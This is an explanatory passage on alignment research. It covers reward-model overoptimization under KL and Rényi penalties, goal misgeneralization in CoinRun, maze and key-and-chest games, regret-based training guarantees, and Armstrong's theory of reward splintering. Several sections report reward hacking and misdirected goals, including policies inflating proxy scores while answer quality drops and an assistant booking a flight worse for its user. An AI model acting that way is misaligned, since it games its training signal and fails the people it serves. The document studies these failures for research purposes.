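A reward model is likely to be most accurate on answers like those it learned from, which usually come from the starting policy or something close to it. Designers therefore often add a KL penalty, which makes distance from that policy costly. Training then maximizes

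E[M] − λ KL(π ‖ π_init),

where M is the proxy reward and λ sets the price of distance. The best policy for this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(M/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With λ = 1, an answer that scores two points more than another gains on it by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

The evidence on how much this helps is mixed. In the 2022 experiments, the gold score depended only on the distance reached, so the penalty helped no more than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that other settings might give a different result. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the penalty helped a lot with an ordinary reward model but was unnecessary with one designed not to overestimate unfamiliar answers. Liu and colleagues saw no benefit from the penalty and left it out.

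A small divergence also does not guarantee safety. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the accuracy of a model trained on legal reasoning fell from 50% to 33% on 84 test examples, while its divergence from the starting model rose only to about 0.007.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For any level of proxy reward and any limit on the divergence, however small, some policy then reaches that reward within that limit, and its answers may be no better than the starting policy's.

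A hypothetical proxy shows how this works. Suppose that its error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1, and that the error has nothing to do with the quality of the answer. A policy can behave almost exactly as before but occasionally give an answer with an enormous error:

| Errors the new policy favours | Share of such answers at the start | Share under the new policy | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
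|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

The second policy gains as much proxy reward as the first with about a five-hundredth of the KL divergence. If the errors were standard normal, raising their average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 15²/2, or 112.5. In both rows, the average quality of the answers is unchanged.

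The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. They tested two open reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed.

That leaves the declines in the 2022 experiments to explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on the true reward. They give an example in which the true reward is standard normal and the proxy is exact, except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with a variance of 4. This proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, and its errors are light-tailed. But nearly all the states with a very high proxy score are mediocre ones with lucky noise, so the average true reward among them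 never grows beyond a fixed level. (The paper gives that level as 0. It should be 1, because states near the top of the noisy range need slightly less luck.)

A later reply proposes a different penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which charges more for making a rare answer much more common. For order 2 it is

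D₂(P ‖ Q) = ln Σ P(x)²/Q(x).

In the table, the Rényi divergence rises from the first policy to the second, while the KL divergence falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward if the tails shrink at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ. Many heavy-tailed distributions meet this condition, but the power law in the table does not.

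They also trained a small language model on proxy rewards made heavy-tailed by raising them to a high power. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under the Rényi penalties. Because the researchers created the heavy tails themselves, this supports their account of the mechanism but doesn't show that ordinary reward models have the problem. The theorem also limits only the proxy reward, so a policy can stay within that limit and still give worse answers, as in the 2022 experiments.

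### Shift that the optimizer causes

An extremal Goodhart effect also involves a distribution shift. Optimization moves the system out of the states where people had found the proxy accurate and into states where nobody had checked it.

The fog in the orchard did not depend on what the robot was trying to do, and it hid ripe and unripe fruit alike. An optimizer, by contrast, moves towards states that the proxy scores highly, and the unfamiliar states that score highest are disproportionately ones it overrates. A reward model could therefore be right about 99 in 100 unfamiliar answers and still be wrong about most of the ones that training selects.

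Even best-of-n sampling causes this shift, although every candidate comes from the starting policy. The starting policy would match the best of 60,000 answers only about once in 60,000 attempts. The proxies in the 2022 experiments were trained on at most 90,000 comparisons spread over many prompts, so their training data probably contained few answers of that kind.

If the shift is responsible for the decline, fresh labels from the new region should help. Gao and colleagues work this out for reinforcement learning that covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

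R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Relabelling adds βd ln k to the gold score but does not change the α term. That term includes the loss from ordinary noise, which occurs even without distribution shift. An employer who hires the applicant with the best test score tends to overestimate that person, even if the applicants are similar to those of previous years.

### Why a vocabulary change is different

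Relabelling works because the gold model can score every answer, including the bad ones at the end of training. The goal in these experiments is definite by construction, so anyone with access to the gold model can check the decline. In the longer corridor, by contrast, nobody could have looked up the value of "stand in the third square". Some critics doubt that people have a goal as definite as the gold model's.

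The ambiguity in the corridor also did not depend on a faulty proxy or on selection for high utility. An agent that had never acted on its goal would have faced the same ambiguity as soon as it adopted the better model.

An agent can replace its whole ontology while d, the distance from the starting policy, is still 0. At that point optimization has not yet done any damage, and none of the agent's actions have changed. A KL penalty would keep its behaviour close to what it was, but would not determine what its goal means in the new ontology. Whether such caution is still useful is a separate question.

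An ontological crisis can lead to a Goodhart effect, because a utility function translated into the new ontology may be only a proxy for what the designers want. An agent that maximized de Blanc's translated function might choose the alcove with the poster whenever it was easier to reach than the real end of the corridor.

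## A game agent runs past the coin it was trained to collect

The corridor agent that stops at the poster maximizes a faulty substitute for its designers' goal, but the robot that collected red balls went wrong even though its designers had rewarded exactly what they wanted. Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of this second kind of failure. Their best-known example uses a simple video game called CoinRun.

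### A coin that was always at the end

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so their layouts differ. The agent sees only the pixels on the screen. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent, a neural network, on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. In all of these levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

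They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random, reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. "Move right" and "get the coin" had earned the same points throughout training, but in these tests the agent's behaviour fitted only "move right".

The training levels had varied layouts, but the coin was always at the end. The variety gave the agent skills that worked in new levels, whereas agents trained on too few layouts tend to memorize sequences of moves that are useless elsewhere. However, the agent could not learn from these levels whether the coin or the end of the level mattered. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often in the test, and more randomization helped further.

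Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another learning algorithm and ten training runs. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also collected coins everywhere else. Varying the target's location helped less in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes with cheese in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they varied the cheese's location within a region around the corner, agents still used its usual location as a guide until the region was quite large.

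The wrong goal can also be an object. In a third game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent took detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

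These researchers set out to produce the failure, but Shah and colleagues also describe a case that nobody had designed. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and it learned to follow a partner that visited them correctly. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and scored far below a policy that moved at random. It kept following the partner even though its inputs included its past rewards, which were evidence that it was going wrong.

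### A yellow gem or a red line

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a different place each time. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines. In CoinRun the coin is worth 10 points wherever it stands, so every test level has a right answer. The gem maze has no right answer until somebody decides whether colour or shape mattered, because the reward was for yellow lines and neither object is a yellow line. The corridor agent's "third square" became ambiguous in a similar way, when two descriptions that had fit the same thing came to fit different things. But the corridor agent's list of states had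 grown, while the maze only combined familiar colours and shapes in new ways.

Shah and colleagues illustrate missing information with an example simple enough to work out by hand. An assistant learns a user's taste in flights by finding weights for the cost, the number of stops, and whether the flight is at night. The user's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. In both of her recorded choices, she took the only direct flight, which happened to be at night. The weights 1, −5 and 2 predict those choices equally well.

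Suppose the assistant now chooses between a direct day flight that costs 4 units and a direct night flight that costs 8. The flights score −4 and −11 under the user's weights, but 4 and 10 under the assistant's. The assistant therefore books the night flight, which is worse for the user in both cost and time of day. A single recorded choice by the user between these two flights would have ruled out the assistant's weights.

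### Which goal the training favours

When several goals fit the training data, which one the agent learns depends on the learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions more easily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that rely on simpler features or provide reward more often than the intended one.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this bias with objects that have one shape and one colour. They trained 108 agents to find a particular object in a maze, and most of the agents then went through a second stage of training with a second object. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, most of which had never been rewarded in training. A single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often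 in 89.7% of unseen pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences even where their training had not determined which object to choose.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the gem result. The earlier test used a single pair of objects, so its result may reflect how that gem and that line looked on the screen.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from the training history. In simplified form, each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the rewarded object's features until the object's value reaches some level V. Each feature's value rises at a rate proportional to the square of its "saliency", or how easily the network picks it up.

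Suppose that shape is twice as salient as colour, and that all values start at zero. Training on a red cross then splits V in the ratio 4 to 1:

| Feature | Value after training on a red cross | Value after further training on a red diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.8V | 0.8V |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.64V |
| Red | 0.2V | 0.36V |

The red diamond starts the second stage at 0.2V because it is red, and the remaining 0.8V splits 4 to 1 again. This agent would prefer a blue cross to a blue diamond, although its most recent training rewarded diamonds. Brown and Young saw the same tendencies in their trained agents, where early values persisted and a feature that an agent already valued held back the learning of new ones. The order of the stages made only a modest difference overall, since a version of the model that ignored it fitted the data almost as well. All the agents used the same type of network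 and learning algorithm, with one training run per history.

### Telling a misdirected agent from a broken one

A low score in a new setting can also mean that the agent has simply stopped working. To separate the two cases, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the path that a policy takes. One explanation is that τ comes from an agent with some goal R. The other is that it comes from a device d, a fixed rule that links each observation to an action. Each explanation gives the path a probability:

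p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

η is the probability one assigns to each goal or device before seeing the path. By the paper's definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new setting is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. One can then use Bayes' rule to infer which goal R′ the policy appears to pursue, since the probability of each goal given the path is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R).

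They tried this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The possible goals were to reach one or another of the accessible squares, and a device could react only to the type of square in front of it. They constructed four kinds of path (a smaller number in the middle columns means a more probable path):

| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
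| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classifies the second and fourth paths as an agent's with equal confidence, and only the reward shows that one of them went to the wrong place.

Langosco and colleagues did not apply the test to CoinRun. The test requires sums over all goals and devices, which soon become too large to compute, and a prior probability for each goal, which is hard to choose. The diagnosis of the CoinRun agent rests on watching it play and on follow-up experiments.

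Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system, including those that receive no rewards. They exclude capability failures by requiring that a little further tuning be enough for the system to achieve the intended goal in the new setting.

### When training cannot rule out the wrong goal

In the simplest theoretical case, two goals have the same ideal policies in every training situation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a lemma about such a pair, where in some other situation every ideal policy for the second goal is very poor for the first. An agent that is skilled at the second goal everywhere still performs perfectly in training, so a training process that could produce any skilled, top-scoring agent could produce this one.

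The orchard with red balls in one training row in a thousand was more realistic, because a few situations did tell the goals apart. In the exact version of that argument, Abdel Sadek and colleagues call each situation, such as one maze with its cheese, a level θ. V^R(π; θ) is the average total reward under goal R that policy π earns in level θ, with later rewards discounted. R is the true goal and R̃ is the proxy goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is ideal for the proxy is also ideal for the true goal:

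argmax V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V^R(π; θ).

A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is ideal for the proxy earns a true reward more than C below the best possible. In a non-distinguishing level, training never penalizes ideal pursuit of the proxy by more than C, whatever happens to policies that pursue the true goal.

A *proxy-distinguishing shift* is a change in the mix of levels between training and deployment. C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. In CoinRun with a fixed coin, α is 0.

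The first theorem underlies the orchard example. Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels to within a tolerance ε, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, some policy within that tolerance maximizes the proxy reward in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best true reward there.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy in every level, in a way that loses more than C in the distinguishing levels. Like the robot that gathered everything red, the policy loses at most α on average in training. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

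Take α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5. The policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance of 0.02. In deployment it falls short by more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A stricter training tolerance of 0.005 would exclude this policy, because a policy that loses more than 0.5 in every distinguishing level loses more than 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 on average in training.

The second theorem changes what training aims at. The regret of a policy in a level is the reward it misses there:

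G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ).

Minimax expected regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary picks the mix of levels Λ that is worst for it:

min_π max_Λ G^R(π; Λ).

Any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best true reward in deployment. This is because the policy can see which level it is in, so one policy could act optimally in every level and have no regret. The minimum is therefore 0, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε under every mix, including the one in deployment. With the numbers above, the shortfall is at most 0.02, whereas ordinary training permitted more than 0.45.

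This proof does not use the proxy, so designers need not know in advance which wrong goal to worry about. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that only these low-regret policies give this protection, because any policy within ε of the best under every possible mix is one of them.

Regret is also a better target than worst-case reward. An adversary that minimizes reward can pick mazes where walls cut off the cheese, which teach a policy nothing. When the researchers tried such an adversary in the cheese maze, typically about 80% of the levels it kept were unsolvable. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing it.

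### The adversary in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theorems in three games on a 13 by 13 grid. The cheese usually lay in the top left corner in the first game and on a dish in the second. In the third, the agent collected keys and opened chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing training levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tested the extremes, where none or all of the levels were distinguishing.

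Ordinary training needed about 10% of such levels to avoid misgeneralization in the first and third games, and about 1% in the second. So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

The regret-based methods store levels in which the agent's estimated regret is high and train on those more often. One can only reuse levels it has already drawn from the training mix. Another, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of levels. All the regret-based methods succeeded at a 1% share in the corner game. ACCEL succeeded in all three games at every share above zero when the researchers computed the exact best possible reward for each level.

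Designers rarely know that best reward, so they usually substitute the highest score the agent has achieved in the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. An agent rarely does well by chance in a level with many keys and few chests, so the estimate there was probably too low. That would have made the regret look small in the levels that mattered most.

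Longer training helped a little. When one level in a thousand was a distinguishing level, agents given ordinary training in the dish game gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million.

The dish game also shows how much inductive bias matters. The researchers had encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position once, to make the dish easier to learn. When each position was encoded only once, all the methods were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare.

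The guarantee assumes that the lists of states and levels are finite and fixed in advance, and that the reward function covers every step between those states. It also assumes that the adversary can reach distinguishing levels. When the training mix had no such levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its alterations could create them, for example by moving the cheese. If the agent cannot observe the whole level, the bound gains an extra term, which can be large.

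The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions are often wrong in rare cases. In the gem maze, an adversary could generate a level with a yellow gem and a red line. But a reward function for yellow lines would give zero reward for either object, so the agent's regret would be zero whichever it chose, and the adversary would not select the level. Someone would first have to decide how much reward each object should give. It is also unclear whether the guarantee would hold if the list of states itself changed.

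### Neither a Goodhart effect nor an ontological crisis

The CoinRun agent was rewarded for collecting the coin, which is what the designers wanted, and the same reward would have applied in the test levels. Because the reward was not a proxy, you can tell this failure from a Goodhart effect by measuring the training reward in the new setting. The CoinRun agent scores badly on the reward it trained on, whereas the language models that were optimized too hard kept scoring higher on their reward model while their answers got worse.

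A Goodhart effect might still be present in one part of the training method, the critic, which learns to predict future reward. The actor, which chooses the moves, learns from the critic's predictions, so the critic is a learned proxy, and it was wrong. Langosco and colleagues compared its predictions on 950 images and found that the predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference.

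But the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, and the actor was not simply maximizing the critic's predictions. The researchers built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, so an actor exploiting the critic would have stayed there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

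CoinRun is not an ontological crisis either, since the coin remained part of the game and of its designers' description of it. It is less clear whether the agent ever represented the coin. Shah and colleagues found that their original agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, so it had mostly been bumping into coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent unable to see the coin would have, which suggests that the coin had some influence.

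The evidence is better for the maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese near the top right corner. Several of its internal channels track where the cheese is. In some mazes the network heads for the corner and in others for the cheese. The agent therefore represented the cheese but often went elsewhere.

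CoinRun would not be an ontological crisis whether or not the agent could represent the coin. If it could, it could still do so in the test levels, and if it never could, it had no goal about coins that a new vocabulary could have left undefined. The answer does affect whether the case counts as goal misgeneralization, because an agent that would need long retraining just to recognize coins would fail Shah and colleagues' capability condition.

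### The dispute over the name

Langosco and colleagues first called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure" and later adopted "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah had proposed. Some alignment researchers think the new name is misleading.

One objection to the term "goal misgeneralization" is that it covers two different problems. One mouse might have a concept of cheese that also includes yellow plastic, which its training mazes never contained. Another might have no interest in cheese and have reached it in training only because it liked corners and bright spots. The first mouse has extended a concept wrongly, but the second never had cheese as its goal, so it has not generalized that goal at all. The remedies differ too, because the first mouse needs a more accurate concept and the second needs to care about one thing instead of several.

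Critics also worry that if the problem sounds like a mistake about concepts, people may expect it to disappear as systems get more intelligent. A more capable system would know what its designers mean by cheese, but it could still pursue something else. The maze network supports this concern, since it tracked the cheese but still often went to the corner.

The best reply is that the name, like the definitions behind it, describes behaviour. "It goes for the coin" accurately described what the agent did in training, but not what it did once the coin moved. This justifies the name, but a designer still can't tell from the diagnosis which of the two mice is in the maze. Finding out requires looking inside the network or testing the agent on many more levels.

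Ngo (2026) argues more broadly, in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, that alignment researchers wasted time, and sometimes confused themselves, by recasting ideas such as inner misalignment in terms familiar to machine-learning researchers. Inner misalignment, a concept they already had, means that a trained system's own goal differs from the one its training rewarded. Ngo's example of a recast term is "misgeneralization", which implies that there is a correct way to generalize. He thinks that "correct generalization isn't a well-defined concept".

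It is well defined for CoinRun because the designers fixed the reward before the test, and that reward applies to every level the game can generate. Those terms also made it possible to state the two theorems and to measure how rare distinguishing levels can be. Ngo grants that machine-learning researchers are good at pushing alignment researchers to be more precise.

His complaint is stronger where no reward function covers the new situation, as with the gem and the line. It also applies to agents whose model of the world contains more than the designers' list of states. The formal definition compares R with R′ as functions over the same states. If the agent's goal refers to things outside those states, the two functions have different domains, and nobody can compare them without a translation.

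## A classifier meets objects its training never showed

A classifier that meets an unfamiliar fruit has to apply a rule it learned from other fruits. Similarly, the robot had to apply its old goal to its new model of fruit. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, treats these as instances of one problem. If he is right, a vocabulary change is closely related to a distribution shift, and remedies for one might work for the other.

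### What shifts in a distribution shift

Let x be the input to a classifier, such as a photograph of a fruit, and y the correct label, "ripe" or "unripe". The cases that the classifier meets follow a joint distribution, which one can split in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y).

Covariate shift, such as the fog in the orchard, changes p(x) but leaves p(y|x) the same, while label shift changes p(y) but leaves p(x|y) the same.

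We can correct a classifier for label shift if we know the new label frequencies, p(y). Suppose a late harvest raises the share of ripe fruit from 20% to 80%, but ripe and unripe fruit each look as they did before. The prior odds of ripeness go from 1:4 to 4:1, so by Bayes' rule we multiply the classifier's odds of ripeness for every photograph by 16. A fruit that used to have an even chance of being ripe now has a chance of 16/17, or about 94%.

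In concept shift, p(y | x) itself changes. The grower might plant a variety that is ripe when green, so that a photograph that used to be correctly labeled "unripe" should now usually be labeled "ripe". Despite the name, the vocabulary stays the same, since the inputs are still photographs and the labels are still "ripe" and "unripe". The grower can get new labels by biting into the fruit, and retraining on them would repair the classifier. A vocabulary change alters the sets that x and y range over, so there is no new p(y | x) to compare with the old one.

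Hodge and colleagues describe a version of concept shift in which new knowledge changes what a label means, which is closer to an ontological crisis. But by the time there are new labels to learn from, somebody has decided the new meaning. An ontological crisis comes earlier, when the agent has the new knowledge and nobody has decided what the label should cover.

Image-classification researchers also use the term semantic shift, which means that the images show kinds of object not covered by any training label. *ImageNet-OOD* presents a set of images that separates semantic shift from covariate shift, and finds that the usual out-of-distribution detectors react more strongly to covariate shift. If the training labels include apples but not quinces, a detector might therefore flag a foggy photograph of an apple and miss a clear one of a quince. The quince gives the designers a reason to add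 a label, but the classifier's list of labels stays the same until they do.

### A probe that ranks texts the wrong way round

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured a shift between two kinds of German text. The classifiers were probes, simple linear classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as their input. Their task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. One can score such a probe by giving it one AI text and one human text and checking whether it ranks the AI text higher, which would happen in 50% of pairs by chance. (Laubrock reports a related measure, d′, from which the percentages here follow.)

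Probes trained and tested on newspaper articles typically ranked 97% of pairs correctly, and those trained and tested on short chat messages ranked 83% correctly. When Laubrock applied the newspaper probes to the chats in two Gemma models, they ranked only about 37% correctly, which is worse than chance. Probes trained on the chats and applied to the newspaper articles did better than chance, at 60% to 73%.

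The inputs had clearly changed. The relation between inputs and labels had also changed, at least for the properties these probes relied on, because some properties that marked AI writing in the newspaper marked human writing in the chats. But if x is the whole text, including the signs that it is a chat message, one rule could rank both kinds of text correctly, and p(y | x) might not have changed. The type of shift therefore depends on which features count as the input. The vocabulary did not change, because the probes used the same activations and the same two labels throughout, and every text had a known author.

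Laubrock also tested how language models respond when told about a label shift. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of the answer "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. Six models without post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, raised the log-odds by only 6% to 51% of that amount. After post-training, five of the six raised them too much, by 1.3 to 3.9 times the correct amount, though the size of the effect depended on the wording.

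### Red cubes and blue eggs

Armstrong's theory starts from the triple that described the fruit robot's model: features F, environments E and probabilities Q. A new model M\* = {F\*, E\*, Q\*} is a refinement of M if it covers everything M covered and is better by some criterion, such as accuracy or simplicity. To make "covers" exact, Armstrong uses a map q from new environments to old ones, which has to reach every old environment. Several new environments may map to the same old one. The map needs to be defined only on a part of E\*, called E\*₀, since the new model may also cover situations that the old one did not. Translated back through q, the new model's predictions are

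Q\*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q\*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂)),

and these have to be at least as good as Q.

For example, the ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. Van der Waals's equation adds the volume of the molecules themselves, which differs from gas to gas. The map q drops this extra feature, so a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen both map to "a litre of gas".

A reward R on the old model also has to move to the new one. Armstrong calls R\* a refactoring of R if

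R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*)) for every e\* in E\*₀.

The map q does the job that φ did in the corridor, except that φ could spread one new square over several old ones.

To show how a refactoring can fail to be unique, Armstrong borrows Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a factory that handles two kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night, and bleggs are furred blue eggs that glow. The old model has features only for colour and texture, and the reward counts red objects. The refined model adds shape and glow. In that model one could count the red objects, the smooth ones, the cubes or the dark ones, or use any weighted sum

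R\* = α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1.

Each of these formulas gives 1 for a rube and 0 for a blegg. Infinitely many refactorings are possible, but they all agree on every object in the factory, so the extra features have done no harm.

Then a red, dark cube arrives that is covered in fur:

| Reward in the refined model | Ordinary rube | Ordinary blegg | Furred red cube |
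|---|---|---|---|
| Count red objects | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Count smooth objects | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight all four features equally | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last row is one of Armstrong's own examples, a reward that fits every training object but penalizes redness. In general the furred cube is worth 1 − β, which could be any number because the weights can be negative. The old reward doesn't determine which, because "red" and "smooth" applied to exactly the same objects in the old model. Counting red objects was therefore the same function as counting smooth ones, just as "third from the left" and "second from the right" were once the same square.

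The definition is still too loose. Suppose the next object is an ordinary rube. "Count the red objects except this one" agrees with the old reward on every earlier object, so it is also a refactoring. By this standard, any new object would make the reward ambiguous. Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" refactorings, which roughly match the old reward and are simple to express in the new features. A refinement splinters a reward if it leaves no unique natural refactoring.

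He admits that words like "simply" are vague. A rule about temperature is short in a model that has temperature as a feature, but longer in one that records only the deviation from a standard temperature. The right extension may not be simple, either. One reader of Armstrong's proposal imagined that the factory keeps a rube and a blegg in a display case for visitors, and the sorting robot should leave those two alone. Splintering can therefore show that a question is open, but the natural way to extend a rule isn't guaranteed to be the right one.

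### One large step or several small ones

The order in which an agent learns things can hide a splintering. Suppose that in training every cube is red and every egg is blue, while in the wider world any colour can go with any shape. An agent might model either world with colour alone or with colour and shape:

| Features in the model | Training world | Wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Count red objects | Count red objects |
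| Colour and shape | Red objects and cubes give the same count | Red objects and cubes give different counts |

An agent starts in the top left cell with the reward "count red objects". If it first moves to the wider world, it can still describe objects only by colour, so the only natural refactoring of the reward is to count red objects. If it then adds shape to its model, its reward already covers every object by colour, so it goes on counting red ones, and the reward has not splintered at either step.

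A direct move from the top left to the bottom right gives a different result. In the richer model, the training reward might have counted red objects or cubes. In a warehouse with three red cubes, two red eggs and four blue cubes, the count would be 5 for red objects or 7 for cubes. A chain of natural refactorings therefore need not be natural as a whole. The agent that took small steps has no doubt about what to count, but only because it settled the question before its model could distinguish the two options.

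The result also depends on which objects q is defined on. If q drops the shape of every object in the wider world, a red egg counts as "red" and the reward carries over exactly. The ambiguity appears only if q is defined just on objects that could have occurred in training. Armstrong's rule is to look for splintering directly from the training model, which amounts to restricting q in this way.

This is goal misgeneralization described in terms of refinement. If the designers wanted cubes, R is the number of cubes and the learned R′ is the number of red objects. The two coincide in training and diverge later, as the coin and the end of the level did in the game. The designers' intention makes one of these counts an error. Armstrong's definition leaves that intention out, so it gives the same result whether the designers always wanted cubes or never thought about it.

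Elsewhere he does distinguish between preferences that people have not expressed in enough detail, where more feedback will help, and preferences that are themselves undefined, where more feedback will not be enough. "Honour" once seemed to name a single thing, but it now covers reputation, integrity, a code of conduct and chastity, among other things. An AI whose builders had told it long ago to increase people's honour would need somebody to choose among these meanings.

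### The case for a single problem

Another reader asked how splintering differs from existing machine learning ideas, such as underspecification. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad) uses that term for cases where several models are equally accurate on familiar data but differ in other ways that matter, such as their performance on unfamiliar data. The example of the red objects and the cubes fits this description without any theory of refinement.

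The theory adds something when the features recorded during training left out the important one. Suppose every rube in training contained palladium, but nobody had looked inside one. Later the robot gets an instrument that identifies metals and finds that many rubes elsewhere contain vanadium. By comparing its new model with the training world, it can work out that training never determined whether the metal mattered. A detector that uses only the recorded features would not flag the vanadium rubes, because they look like all the others. The comparison requires somebody to find out what the training rubes contained, perhaps by opening a few that the factory kept.

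Armstrong applies the same check to an agent whose reward might refer either to objects or to its detectors' signals about them. In training, the signals always matched the objects. He connects nearly every problem in AI safety to splintering, but acknowledges that an idea that seems to fit everything deserves suspicion.

### White cats and black dogs

The main objection came in a comment on Armstrong's proposal, very probably by Koen Holtman. The commenter refers to a section on symbol grounding (the link between a symbol in a model and the thing it stands for) in their own paper, and Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) contains a matching section.

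Holtman imagines a classifier for colour pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel. Its features F are one symbol for each of the 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures, plus the symbols "cat" and "dog". Q gives the probability of "cat" for each picture. The training pictures show only black cats and white dogs, so the classifier learns to go by colour. It then misclassifies pictures of white cats and black dogs. It is clearly out of its distribution, yet F and Q have not changed since training ended. Holtman concludes that moving out of distribution happens to a system, while splintering is something a learning system does to itself.

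The disagreement is about E. For Armstrong, E contains only the environments where the model is roughly valid, and he counts a move from training to a larger test environment as a refinement even if the features stay the same. On his account, white cats were outside E at first, and the model changed when E grew to include them. Holtman's Q has a value for every possible picture from the beginning, so nothing had to be added for white cats. Both accounts are consistent, but Armstrong's uses "refinement" for both a change in features and an expansion of E. If "vocabulary change" requires a change in F, the white cats are a case of distribution shift without a vocabulary change. The fruit robot changed its vocabulary without a distribution shift when it adopted its new model in an unchanged orchard. Since either can happen without the other, a vocabulary change is not a kind of distribution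 shift.

Holtman also offers a compromise, in which splintering can happen either because a system lands out of distribution or because it updates itself. Some of Armstrong's measures of splintering would respond to both causes, and others only to updates.

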